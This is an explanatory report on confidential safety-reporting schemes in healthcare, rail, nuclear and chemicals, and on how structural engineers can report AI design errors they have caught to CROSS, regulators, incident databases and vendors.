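In May 2022 Marietta Jones, a patient at a hospital in Paducah, Kentucky, fell on her way to the bathroom and broke her hip. A caregiver was with her, but Jones was confused from her illness and could not remember the fall. When she sued, the hospital refused to hand over an 8-page incident report and a 40-page root cause analysis, its investigation of why the fall happened. The hospital's director of patient safety said under oath that both had gone to a patient safety organization (PSO).

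Justice Bisig (2025), writing for the Supreme Court of Kentucky in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, ruled that the whole root cause analysis was privileged, including its account of the facts, but that the incident report was not. Kentucky requires hospitals to track incidents, and this hospital's policy required nurses to complete a report on any fall before the end of their shift. The hospital would have needed the report even if no patient safety organization (PSO) existed, so sending it to one did not make it privileged.

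Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep the facts and the analysis in separate documents. The one-page record for the floor beam puts the wrong moment and its probable cause on the same form. If engineers ever obtained a similar privilege, they would probably have to split that form.

A hospital may also lose the privilege if it can't prove that a document reached a PSO. *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Elser, describes a case in which a healthcare network had to disclose its reports because it had not shown that a PSO had received and reviewed them. The firm points out that the network was relying on a part of the Act that covers internal deliberations and doesn't require sending them to a PSO.

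Other courts have interpreted the privilege more broadly. *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* concerned a doctor who had sued her former employers for discrimination and wanted their quality files. The lower court ordered the employers to produce them. Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections* reports that the federal appeals court found this order wrongly limited the privilege to documents with no other purpose. The appeals court also accepted that a provider may use privileged material internally for other purposes, including discipline, which helps hospitals but is less reassuring for a nurse who has reported a mistake.

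In March 2026 a Pennsylvania court upheld the federal privilege for three documents about a hospital's mishandling of fetal remains, but Judge Murray (2026) dissented. Hospitals also find the protections hard to navigate, as the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) notes in *Patient Safety Organizations*.

### What hospitals still fail to report

The inspector general's staff examined the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 events that had harmed a patient and later asked the hospitals about 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had not recorded 49% of these events.

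Fear of lawyers explains only part of the underreporting. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often said that they didn't consider the event to be harm or didn't normally record events of that kind. Many hospitals defined harm narrowly. Legal privilege doesn't help when nobody thinks to report an event. A design office could have the same problem if engineers regard correcting a chatbot as ordinary editing. HHS OIG notes that hospitals missed 86% of harm events in its 2012 report, so they seem to have improved.

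Few of the events became known outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* follows the 94 events that hospitals had definitely recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79, so 12 of the 94 events, or about 13%, reached an outside body. Fifteen is a small sample, but it suggests that hospitals don't always report events even when the law requires it.

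By 2019 more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO, and nearly all of those found it valuable, according to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that, although the programme had helped some hospitals improve, it had fallen short on learning at a national scale.

The shortfall exists even though the national database contains 3,087,813 reports dated from 2016 to 2025, or about 309,000 a year, according to the *NPSD Chartbooks* from AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees the programme. AHRQ warns in its *Data Submissions Dashboard* that nobody can calculate the true frequency of events from these reports, because reporting is voluntary and only some PSOs contribute.

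### ECRI's channel for AI errors

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates the safety of medical care and equipment, has taken confidential reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near-misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Healthcare staff can report a suspected AI error whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first.

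ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they send a description and recommendations to those affected, such as manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Investigating each report suits engineering better than collecting unverified accounts, as ASRS does, but it is slower and needs more specialists.

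ECRI also runs a PSO, which has gathered more than 8 million reports. The Problem Reporting Network is a separate service, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the Act's privilege covers reports sent there.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common AI errors are in medicine. The people who were unsure are the most interesting group, because finding out about such errors is part of their job. Partners in engineering firms might well give similar answers.

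Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37%), AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, much as some site apps draft an engineer's visit report.

The new channel depends on people making the effort to use it. Earlier in 2026 ECRI ranked the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its patient safety concerns, with AI in diagnosis first. ECRI blames under-reporting on complicated reporting systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

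### Confidential reporting on the railways

CIRAS is a British non-profit that has taken safety concerns from railway workers since 1996. It passes messages between a worker and a company without telling the company who the worker is. The worker talks to an analyst, who asks detailed questions and writes a report that leaves out anything that could identify the worker. The company investigates and replies. CIRAS then gives the reply to the worker, who can comment or ask more questions. When the case closes, CIRAS destroys the identifying details.

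Suppose a graduate engineer reports to a similar scheme that her firm lets a chatbot carry out design checks, and the firm replies that a chartered engineer signs every check. If she reported anonymously, the matter probably ends there, because the scheme can't ask her about the reply and she may never see it.

If the report was confidential, an analyst can phone the person who made it. She explains that the chartered engineer signs without opening the calculation. The analyst then asks the firm what the signatory actually reviews, and the firm still doesn't know who raised the concern. One of the main reasons CIRAS gives for not taking anonymous reports is that it couldn't ask or answer further questions.

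The disadvantage is that the graduate has to trust the scheme with her name. People who fear reprisals may be unwilling to do that, though Wei and Heim note that such fears persist even in anonymous systems. They see a stronger case for anonymity when the reporter had no part in the incident, which may be true of a member of the public.

CIRAS also leaves out details such as job titles, and mentions a location only if enough people work there to hide the reporter. If the reporter works at a very small firm, an engineering host could keep the report until it had similar ones from other firms, then issue a general warning without contacting the reporter's firm. When a concern is about a particular person, CIRAS directs the reporter to other routes, such as a whistleblowing service.

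The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA runs for American railways, is closer to ASRS, which NASA also runs. Participating railways sign agreements that can protect reporters from fines and, unlike ASRS, from discipline by their employer. Its weakness is that each railway has to agree to take part. Wei and Heim cite a 2022 count of only 23 participants among some 800 American railways, and some had left because they thought the scheme ineffective.

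Low participation also makes each report expensive. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates 4,000 reports a year for C3RS and 126,000 for ASRS, with processing costs of roughly $3 million a year for each scheme. That is about $750 per railway report and $24 per aviation report. Airlines forward most of the aviation reports electronically, and NASA analyses only some of them in full, so the cheaper reports also get less analysis. If an engineering host had the same budget and received the 9,500 reports a year from the earlier example, each would cost about $316.

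### Pressure from other operators in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that other operators could make the same mistake. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, when a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979. They too cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted.

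The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly so that plants would learn from each other's events. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and does similar work internationally. Plants report their events, including minor ones. Analysts look for problems that could affect other plants and send members an account of what happened and what to do about it.

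Nuclear operators contribute reports because review teams check their plants. The teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each American site about every two years and look at how well it has acted on earlier warnings. INPO then rates the plant, and chief executives hear the ratings in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The companies also know that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Structural engineers have less of this shared interest, because a collapse usually damages the firm's reputation more than the profession's.

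Members can read the detailed reports, but the public generally can't. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the nuclear regulator's refusal to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. This confidentiality lets operators be frank with each other, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the exchange works. The public can still read about the more serious events, because operators have to report those separately to the regulator, normally within 60 days.

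Countries also share reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Wei and Heim explain that the agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it joins the agency's own. National staff can then filter out events of only local interest. An engineering firm could likewise keep reports about its own badly worded templates in-house and send the host reports of faults in tools that other firms use.

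### Access in return for reports in chemicals

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers created the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. CCPS runs the Process Safety Incident Database, where chemical companies share accounts of leaks, fires, explosions and near-misses. CCPS required companies that wanted to read the database to contribute their own incidents. Readers see what failed and why, but not which company had the incident.

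This gives a company a reason to contribute even if no one can fine it or inspect its plants. But a company can meet the requirement by reporting only its least embarrassing incidents, and if only contributors can read the database, small companies with nothing to report may miss the warnings. CCPS partly addresses this by publishing the *Process Safety Beacon*, a one-page monthly bulletin that anyone can read for free. An engineering host could similarly give contributing firms the full records and publish short warnings for everyone else.

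The schemes differ as follows:

| Scheme | Host | Protection | Readers | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US healthcare | PSOs, with a national database under AHRQ | Legal privilege | PSOs; the public sees summaries | About 309,000 in the national database |
| AI in healthcare | ECRI | Confidentiality | ECRI; others receive hazard reports | Too new to say |
| British rail | CIRAS | Company never learns the reporter's name | The company concerned | Probably hundreds |
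| US rail | NASA | De-identification; limits on fines and discipline | Railways and their regulator | About 4,000 |
| Nuclear power | INPO and WANO | Access mostly limited to members | Operators | No reliable public figure |
| Chemicals | CCPS | Company's name removed | Participating companies | No reliable public figure |

### Lessons from nine industries for AI reporting

Wei and Heim (2025) compared nine American industries to find practices that AI reporting schemes could borrow. The nine include healthcare, rail and nuclear power but not chemical manufacturing as such, and none of the reporting systems they compared is for AI.

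Wei and Heim used earlier articles as a starting point to choose industries with well-established reporting, then picked systems from each. They classified every system by seven features, including its purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and who knows the reporter's name. This method can show which arrangements are common, but not whether they reduce accidents. Wei and Heim also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs.

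Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and near-misses often go into the same system as events that caused harm. Wei and Heim found general agreement that people who report their own near-misses should not face punishment. Reports also need enough detail about the exchange between the user and the system, which is another reason to save the prompt.

Compulsory reporting mostly applies to deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. It can produce many reports. By one estimate, manufacturers who are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But severe harm is rare, so a scheme that relied on compulsory reports alone would miss most of the lessons from near-misses.

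The wording of a compulsory reporting threshold affects what companies disclose. Some American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An engineering rule that exempted any error "corrected during checking" would invite the same behaviour, because a firm could describe almost any late correction as a check.

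Wei and Heim also found that few systems aim for both learning and accountability, for much the same reason that the FAA handed ASRS to NASA. Regulators generally run the compulsory systems, and bodies without enforcement powers tend to run those meant for learning. A regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that would make it look bad.

Accepting reports from people in different roles also helps. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Fabricators and site engineers could do the same for design errors, since they see the ones that checkers missed.

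For structural engineering, this favours a voluntary near-miss scheme under an independent host, separate from any legal duty to report a dangerous structure. A licensing board would be a less suitable host because it can take away engineers' licences, although it already has all their addresses.

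## Choosing where to send a report

Structural engineers can report confidentially to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), an independent scheme that collects structural and fire safety concerns in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australasia. It is probably the most useful place outside the firm to send most caught AI errors. The law also requires engineers to report a few errors to a regulator, and anyone can report a fault to the company that sold the software. Public databases of AI incidents are of little use to a design office.

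### How old CROSS is

ICE and IStructE launched CROSS, the confidential reporting scheme, in 2005. They had founded a separate body, SCOSS (the Standing Committee on Structural Safety), in 1976. Both dates come from the timeline in *CROSS update* (Soane, 2023), which is the account to trust because Soane founded the scheme. IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety* (2025) also dates CROSS to 2005, but ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment* gives SCOSS's founding date, 1976, instead.

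The confusion probably comes from later name changes. The committee and the scheme came together in 2012 as Structural-Safety, and in 2021 the whole organisation took the name CROSS, according to Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK*. Tracing the present organisation back to its beginning therefore leads to the committee.

The institutions set up the committee after several structural disasters, including the partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block, in 1968. International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS UK marks 20 years of confidential safety reporting* recounts that from the start the committee wanted a way for engineers to report problems without fear of blame. Arranging one took almost thirty years, and Soane modelled the scheme on ASRS.

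An Australian branch followed in 2018, and an American one, run by the Structural Engineering Institute of the American Society of Civil Engineers, in 2019. *The Formation, Development, and Future of CROSS* (2022) describes the ultimate aim as a global network of such schemes that exchange reports. This would suit AI errors particularly well, because engineers in Leeds and Denver may well ask the same model for a bending moment even though they work to different codes.

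### What happens to a report

Suppose an engineer notices that a chatbot keeps leaving out the strength reduction for bolts that pass through a thick packing plate, and she fills in the form on the CROSS website. *Sharing structural and fire safety intelligence* (Gibbins, 2021) describes how CROSS handles reports. A few staff read the report, decide how to deal with it, and remove anything that could identify her, the building or the project. A panel of experts adds comments on what went wrong and what others can learn. After a legal review, the engineer reads the text, and CROSS then publishes it.

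CROSS is a confidential scheme, though some descriptions call its reports anonymous. Staff have to know who the engineer is so that they can send her the final text, and she can then tell them if colleagues would recognise the job from, say, its unusual roof. The panel members are volunteers whom the professional institutions choose for their experience. They see the report only after staff have removed the identifying details.

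A published CROSS report begins with a one- or two-sentence overview, so that busy readers can decide whether the rest concerns them. According to *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025), the main lessons come next, sorted by discipline, followed by the edited report and the panel's comments. Anyone can read the published report for free. CROSS also issues safety alerts on significant concerns, often after receiving several reports of the same problem.

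CROSS accepts near-misses as well as failures, and IStructE's *CROSS* tells members that no issue is too big or too small. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *How voluntary occurrence reporting helps us learn and improve*, reporters can also describe things that went well, such as a successful fix. A checker who stops a wrong formula before it reaches a drawing has made such a fix, so the scheme's existing rules cover a caught AI error.

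CROSS is the wrong place for an accusation. If the engineer wants to report that her director makes junior staff sign calculations they have not read, CROSS will send her to a regulator. Hazards Forum's *Engineered Systems Special Interest Group* (2025), a record of a meeting about the scheme, states that CROSS is not a whistleblowing platform. According to the same record, one reason for the legal review is to avoid problems with possible prosecutions.

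### The missing name of the software

The reports about faulty models that the magazine Building Engineer has reprinted identify the designer's software only as "a 3D finite element package". Leaving out the product's name is a drawback for anyone who wants to warn others about an AI tool. CROSS may have good legal reasons to omit it, and the name often hardly matters, because an engineer can misrepresent a brick wall in almost any analysis program.

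With the packing plate, however, the model's name and version are the most useful facts in the report. Without them, the published lesson is only to check the bolts in a chatbot's answer, which careful engineers already do. The reporter should put the name, version and date in the submission anyway, because CROSS staff can't otherwise tell that three reports concern the same tool. She should also ask whether the published text will include them. If it won't, she has a good reason to tell the vendor too.

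### How many reports CROSS can handle

CROSS receives few reports. It had collected more than 1,000 in the 16 years to 2021. In *Safety reports stress need for cultural change*, Livesey (2023) counted just over 100 new ones in the 23 months after CROSS's March 2021 relaunch, a third of them about fire. Both figures amount to roughly 50 to 65 reports a year, fewer than ASRS receives in an average morning.

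The Institution of Civil Engineers has about 97,000 members and the Institution of Structural Engineers about 29,000. At 50 reports a year, that is about one report a year for every 2,500 members. The true rate among British designers is somewhat different, because some people belong to both institutions, many members work abroad and non-members can report too. Even so, the typical engineer very likely comes across something worth reporting more often than this rate implies.

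At its recent pace, CROSS would need almost two centuries to receive the 9,500 reports that the firms in the earlier example would send in a year. Volunteers comment on each report, and the scheme costs about £750,000 a year to run, according to Hazards Forum. If all that money went on publishing 50 reports a year, each would cost £15,000. The actual cost per report is lower because the money also pays for alerts, newsletters and a website, but this process is still much too thorough for thousands of small AI errors.

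A firm should therefore be selective, favoring errors that other firms are likely to meet, such as a fault in a widely used tool, and errors that got past a competent independent check. It can combine repeats of the same error in one report. A single report that "the tool omitted the reduction on 14 projects between March and June" is more persuasive than 14 separate reports and takes the panel far less time to review.

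According to Soane, 32% of the reports CROSS receives are about design, 47% about construction, 20% about buildings in use and 1% about demolition. At 50 reports a year, about 16 would concern design. Two or three good AI reports a month would more than double that number, and the panel would probably notice any pattern in them quickly.

### The official voluntary scheme

CROSS-UK also runs the voluntary occurrence reporting system required by the Building Safety Act 2022, which Parliament passed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. The Act requires the Building Safety Regulator to appoint someone to run the system independently of both the regulator and the government. CROSS-UK ran it on an interim basis from April 2023. In July 2025, after a competitive tender, the Health and Safety Executive, acting as the regulator, appointed CROSS-UK to run it until at least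 2028.

The appointment changes little about how to report an AI error that someone has caught. It does make CROSS more likely to survive, because the scheme now has funding from a public contract as well as the institutions' support. The engineers at the Hazards Forum meeting thought that volunteers could fill some of the gaps in safety investigation, but that professional staff and dedicated funding were vital.

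The Building Safety Regulator promises that it will take no enforcement action as a result of a voluntary report, and that CROSS will share no personal data. The regulator can still act on the same problem if it learns of it some other way, and the promise doesn't cover what clients or insurers might do.

The official system formally covers England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments have agreed to let it operate in their countries too. It does not cover Northern Ireland or any country outside the UK, so an engineer in Chicago who reports to the American branch gets confidentiality but can't rely on the British regulator's promise.

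### Software errors in CROSS reports

The Institution of Structural Engineers' review of CROSS reports showed that CROSS has dealt with software errors for years. The individual cases are more useful for judging whether CROSS could handle AI, because changing a word or two would turn some of them into AI cases.

ICE's *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a 2017 report about an eight-storey building whose drawings were missing several columns. The drawings came from a building information model, a 3D computer model that also holds data about each part, and nobody noticed the omission before construction. Someone who checks a drawing looks mainly at what is on it. An AI tool that revises drawings could leave out a column in the same way, and CROSS could easily describe the error.

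A more instructive case concerns a large house whose upper and lower walls did not line up, so a concrete first-floor slab had to carry a blockwork wall across the gap. To save time, the designer modelled the wall as thin concrete. The analysis program then wrongly treated the wall as a deep, stiff beam that helped to hold up the slab.

The effect is large because a beam's stiffness rises with its width and with the cube of its depth. Suppose, with invented dimensions, that the slab is 250 mm thick and the wall is 100 mm thick and 2.4 m high. A metre-wide strip of slab has a stiffness proportional to 1 × 0.25³, or about 0.016. The wall has 0.1 × 2.4³, or about 1.38. If both were concrete, the wall would be nearly 90 times as stiff as the strip and would take most of the load. The program would then calculate little bending in the slab and specify far too little steel.

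Building Engineer's *Cross Report* puts the reinforcement in the finished slab at around 50% of what it needed, and Livesey later put it at less than half. The wall cracked badly. The builders were about to add a 75 mm layer of screed, which would have made the slab heavier, but they propped it up instead. The permanent repair was a heavy steel beam under the wall, and fitting it meant taking down ceilings and moving pipes and cables.

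The panel commented that a quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall could have caught the error, because no blockwork could withstand them. The reporter suggested that checkers should ask for a labelled 3D view of the model. Both checks would work equally well if a chatbot had written the script that built the model. The panel found it disturbing that nobody in the office or on site thought the sparse reinforcement looked odd.

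That slab was a lucky escape, but other reports describe errors that a checker found. In Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228*, a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check some garden-scale retaining walls, 1.2 m high. The designer had no qualification in civil or structural engineering and had relied entirely on a computer program. The design came with more than 40 pages of output, but the engineer concluded that the walls could overturn. A chatbot makes it even easier for an unqualified person to produce long, convincing documents like these.

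Some of the faults were in the software itself. In 2016 a building control officer, who checks designs for compliance with building regulations, noticed a recurring calculation error that turned out to come from a flaw in a design program. Officials are well placed to spot such errors because they see work from many designers, while each designer may see the error only once. For the same reason, they could be good sources of reports about AI if they knew which submissions involved it.

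CROSS (2026) published a report about a steel section with wrong properties in an analysis program's library. A designer who picks that section gets a wrong answer however carefully they build the rest of the model. The closest AI equivalent is a firm's chatbot that draws on a library containing a superseded table. In both cases, a checker who uses the same library will get the same wrong answer.

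Published reports can also bring in new ones. A reader of one report about a concrete frame remembered similar mistakes in a whole-building model they had once checked, and wrote in. The designer had joined masonry walls fully to the slabs, so they seemed to act together. The reader had tried several programs looking for a workaround and found the necessary adjustments fiddly. The panel agreed, and in *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, reprinted by Building Engineer, it warns that software marketers may be tempted to oversell what a program can model, and advises designers to treat masonry walls only as loads in all but exceptional cases. A first published AI report might similarly prompt other engineers to recognise their own errors.

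### Has CROSS published an AI case?

Web and news searches found no CROSS report about an error made by a language model or other modern AI tool. This is weak evidence that none exists, because search engines may not have indexed every report and CROSS may hold submissions it has not yet published. A reporter who didn't know where a number came from can also describe an AI error as a "software" problem or "a calculation error".

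The subject is familiar to the people around CROSS. Jones (2025), in *Roundtable*, summarises a discussion the Institution of Structural Engineers held in June 2025 on the safety risks and benefits of AI in the profession. Soane's list of lessons from CROSS already included poor understanding of computer analysis, and in 2023 the scheme was planning an alert on computer modelling. An engineer who reports an AI case now would show the panel a new cause of a familiar kind of problem.

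The panel will find some AI cases harder to assess than the slab case, because a chatbot may give the right answer when the panel tries the prompt. The reporter should therefore include the saved conversation and the results of any reruns.

### When an English designer must report

A voluntary report to CROSS does not satisfy the separate legal duty to report serious risks in some English buildings. This duty, called mandatory occurrence reporting, covers certain unsafe designs, including unbuilt ones. *Operating a mandatory occurrence reporting system*, the government's guidance, defines a design risk as an aspect of the design which, "if built", would probably endanger the lives of a significant number of people or seriously injure them. The aspect must concern structural integrity or fire safety.

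The duty applies only to work on higher-risk buildings, which are at least 18 m or seven storeys high and are either hospitals, care homes or buildings with at least two homes. The wrong moment in the floor beam of the four-storey office falls outside the duty because the building is too low and nobody lives there. A twenty-storey office tower with no homes also falls outside it, even though its collapse could kill hundreds.

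Suppose an AI-built model of a ten-storey block of flats contains the same mistake as in the house, so that a slab supporting the flats above has half its reinforcement. A checker finds this on 1 March, after the drawings have gone to the contractor. If the slab would probably have failed and endangered many residents, the principal designer, the firm in charge of the design work, must notify the regulator as soon as it can and send a full report within 10 calendar days, by 11 March. The principal contractor has the same duty. An individual designer reports through the system these firms must set up for the project.

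Whether the duty to report covers an error that the designer corrects before sharing the work is less clear. The guidance covers risks that would endanger people "if not remedied", so fixing the design does not in itself remove the duty. But if an engineer deletes a chatbot's wrong answer before it enters any drawing or calculation, it is hard to call that answer an aspect of the design. The firms only have to have the reporting system running before construction begins, so early design errors may precede it. A sensible working rule is to have the principal designer decide whether the duty applies whenever a dangerous error has reached a document that someone else could have used.

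The threshold still excludes most caught AI errors. For example, one undersized beam in a block of flats might injure a few people without endangering a significant number. The duty also does little to spread lessons, since the guidance describes how a report reaches the regulator but not how it would reach other designers. After a mandatory report, an engineer should consider telling CROSS as well.

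None of this depends on whether AI caused the error. British law has no general duty to report AI incidents, and a committee of MPs listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near-misses among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The MPs' proposals concern companies that develop AI, so a law based on them might not cover design offices. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* asks the government to add AI to existing reporting frameworks rather than create new ones. For buildings this advice makes sense, because CROSS already has people who can tell whether an error would have been dangerous, though techUK represents technology companies, which have an interest in fewer rules.

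### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to a national authority. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, and less time if someone has died. A near-miss does not count, because the requirement covers only incidents that led to harm, such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property.

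Even a collapse might not trigger the duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies, but not the design of ordinary buildings. A general chatbot that gives an engineer the wrong formula is therefore unlikely to be a high-risk system. An engineering firm that does use a high-risk system has to tell the provider about a serious incident.

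The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and machinery. Article 73 has little practical effect until then. Even afterwards, it will have little effect for an engineer who has caught an error, so firms can't rely on the AI Act to produce a record of design near-misses.

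### Why public AI databases miss design errors

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are both free to search. The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit links to published accounts, mostly news articles. Editors decide whether an account describes an incident and group accounts of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which scans news from around the world, picks out articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards, and groups those about the same event.

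Neither method can find an event that nobody has written about publicly. When a checker corrects 107 kNm to 160 kNm, journalists don't hear about it, and the client may not either. The calculation belongs to a private project, often under a confidentiality agreement, and the firm has no reason to publicize a mistake it has already corrected.

Many cases of chatbots inventing court decisions have become public because lawyers filed the invented decisions in court and judges wrote about them in rulings that anyone can find. When a design check catches an AI error, the only record is a red mark in a private file. Because of this difference in publicity, the number of entries in a public database doesn't show that chatbots are worse at law than at engineering, or that structural engineering has no AI problem.

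Both databases' definitions could cover a dangerous formula that someone caught. The main obstacle is the lack of anonymity. An engineer could, in principle, publish an article about the beam and submit the link, but readers would then know who wrote it and perhaps which building it concerned. Few employers would allow that when CROSS offers to remove the names first.

Company filings are no substitute. Publicly traded companies have to tell investors about important risks, but a 2026 study could identify only 7 of 307 already known AI incidents, or about 2%, in company filings. An error that wasted ten minutes of an engineer's time is too small to mention to investors, and many engineering practices are partnerships or private companies that publish no such filings.

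The public databases are still useful to engineers for failures that make the news. If an AI-designed structure ever fails that badly, an entry will probably appear within days, and the editors may link it to earlier failures of the same tool in other industries. But a search that finds no caught errors is not evidence that there were none.

### Reporting to the vendor

The software vendor is the only recipient that can change the tool. For conventional engineering software, reporting a fault to the vendor works fairly well. Bentley, an American company that makes structural analysis programs, publishes lists of defects with a reference number, a severity grade and software version numbers for each. One defect graded high in severity is a wrong bending capacity for unsymmetrical steel sections under the Indian code. The release notes in Bentley's *RAM Structural System Help* also describe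 what each error did. Some errors affected only a printed report, while others may have made the analysis wrong. Engineers can use these descriptions to decide whether to reopen finished projects.

Vendors were already sending such warnings thirty years ago. In February 1996, Georgia Tech, the university that produced the structural program GTSTRUDL, mailed an error notice to a customer in Washington State, with an acknowledgement slip to sign and return (*GTSTRUDL Program Report Form*, 1996). The notice had the highest severity grade, "urgent", which covered wrong answers that might not be apparent to the user. By that standard, most of the dangerous errors that chatbots make would be urgent.

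Users also report faults in public. On a forum run by the software company Autodesk, an engineer wrote that its Robot program overstated the strength of square steel tubes under the Canadian code by about 10% (*Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*). The code lists one tube's cross-sectional area as 13,200 mm², but the program's library appeared to use an area about 10% larger. Other users could check the claim in a minute by looking up the same tube. A public post reaches them sooner than a private message to the vendor, although only forum readers will see it. Posting publicly also attaches the engineer's name to an unconfirmed accusation.

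Language models fit this system less well, because a chatbot's developer can rarely find one faulty line of code to replace, and a new version may make the error less often without removing it. Most AI developers let users mark an answer as bad, but users seldom learn what came of it, and there is no public list where other engineers could look up an error such as "omits bolt reduction for packing plates".

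If a tool runs on another company's model, the engineer should report to the company that sold the tool. That company can replace an outdated clause in the tool's library of design codes the same day. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the company has more influence with the model's developer than a single user does.

The firm's record of the error already contains most of what the vendor needs. The engineer should add the shortest prompt that still produces the error and remove the client's name and the project's address. The buttons for marking an answer as bad often send the developer the whole conversation, including any attached drawings, so it is safer to send the report from a new conversation that contains only the beam. The engineer should also ask the vendor whether it has confirmed the error and whether it has told other customers.

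The vendor has a commercial reason to blame the error on a badly worded prompt, and sometimes that will be the cause. CROSS has no commercial interest in the tool, but it can't repair it. An engineer who finds a serious fault in a shared tool should report it to both. If other firms may already be using the wrong result, the engineer should tell the vendor first, because the vendor can switch off a feature long before CROSS's volunteer panel has finished its comments.

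| Channel | Who can report | What it accepts | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS | Anyone who works on structures or fire safety | Concerns, near-misses and successful fixes, whether or not anyone has built the design | Everyone, through free published reports without names |
| Mandatory occurrence reporting in England | People on the project tell its reporting system; the principal designer or contractor tells the regulator | Risks to many people in higher-risk buildings, including designs not yet built | The regulator |
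| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents with actual harm | National authorities |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a link to a published account | Harm and near-harm that is already public | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Mainly software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards in the news | Everyone |
| Software vendor | Any user | Faults in its own product | The vendor, and other users if it tells them |

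## Turning reports into warnings

Suppose an engineering host receives 60 reports of AI errors in three months, and five of them concern bolts that pass through a thick packing plate. Before the host can warn anyone, an analyst has to find out whether the five reports describe the same fault, whether current tools still have it, and how dangerous it is.

### What the analyst does

The analyst first removes duplicates. Two of the five reports come from the same project, one from the designer and one from the fabricator who queried the drawing, so the analyst combines them into one record, leaving four events. Duplicates are common in aviation. Connell (2017) says in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that NASA matched 28% of its 2016 reports to events that other people had apparently also reported. The host has to combine duplicates before it deletes names and project details,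 because those details show that two reports concern the same building. Events on different projects stay separate because they are the evidence that the fault recurs.

The analyst then codes each event by labelling it with the type of error, the task, the tool and version, and the step at which someone caught it. A second analyst should code a sample without seeing the first set of labels. If the two often disagree, the definitions need work. Coding every event in full may take too long. ASRS analysts always fully code five kinds of event, including near midair collisions and loss of control. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports end up in the ASRS database. An engineering host could reserve full coding for errors that would have made a main structural part unsafe or that passed an independent check.

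Events with the same label can have different causes. In three of the four packing-plate events, the engineer described the plate and the chatbot ignored it. In the fourth, the engineer never mentioned the plate. The result was the same, but a better prompt would prevent only the fourth. An analyst needs to know steel connections to tell these causes apart. NASA ASRS (2021) states that its own analysts have at least ten years' experience.

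*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) shows one way to build a list of causes. Hoffmann used more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI leads to harm. Three are unintentional: the AI fails, human oversight fails, or a working system causes harm because of where it is used. She then tested the categories on 200 randomly chosen cases, because the first set was not a random sample and the database had since grown by more than half. The host of an engineering database could draft its list of causes from the first hundred reports and test it on the next hundred. It should allow more than one cause per event, as Hoffmann does, because a dangerous formula that passes a check involves both a faulty tool and a faulty check.

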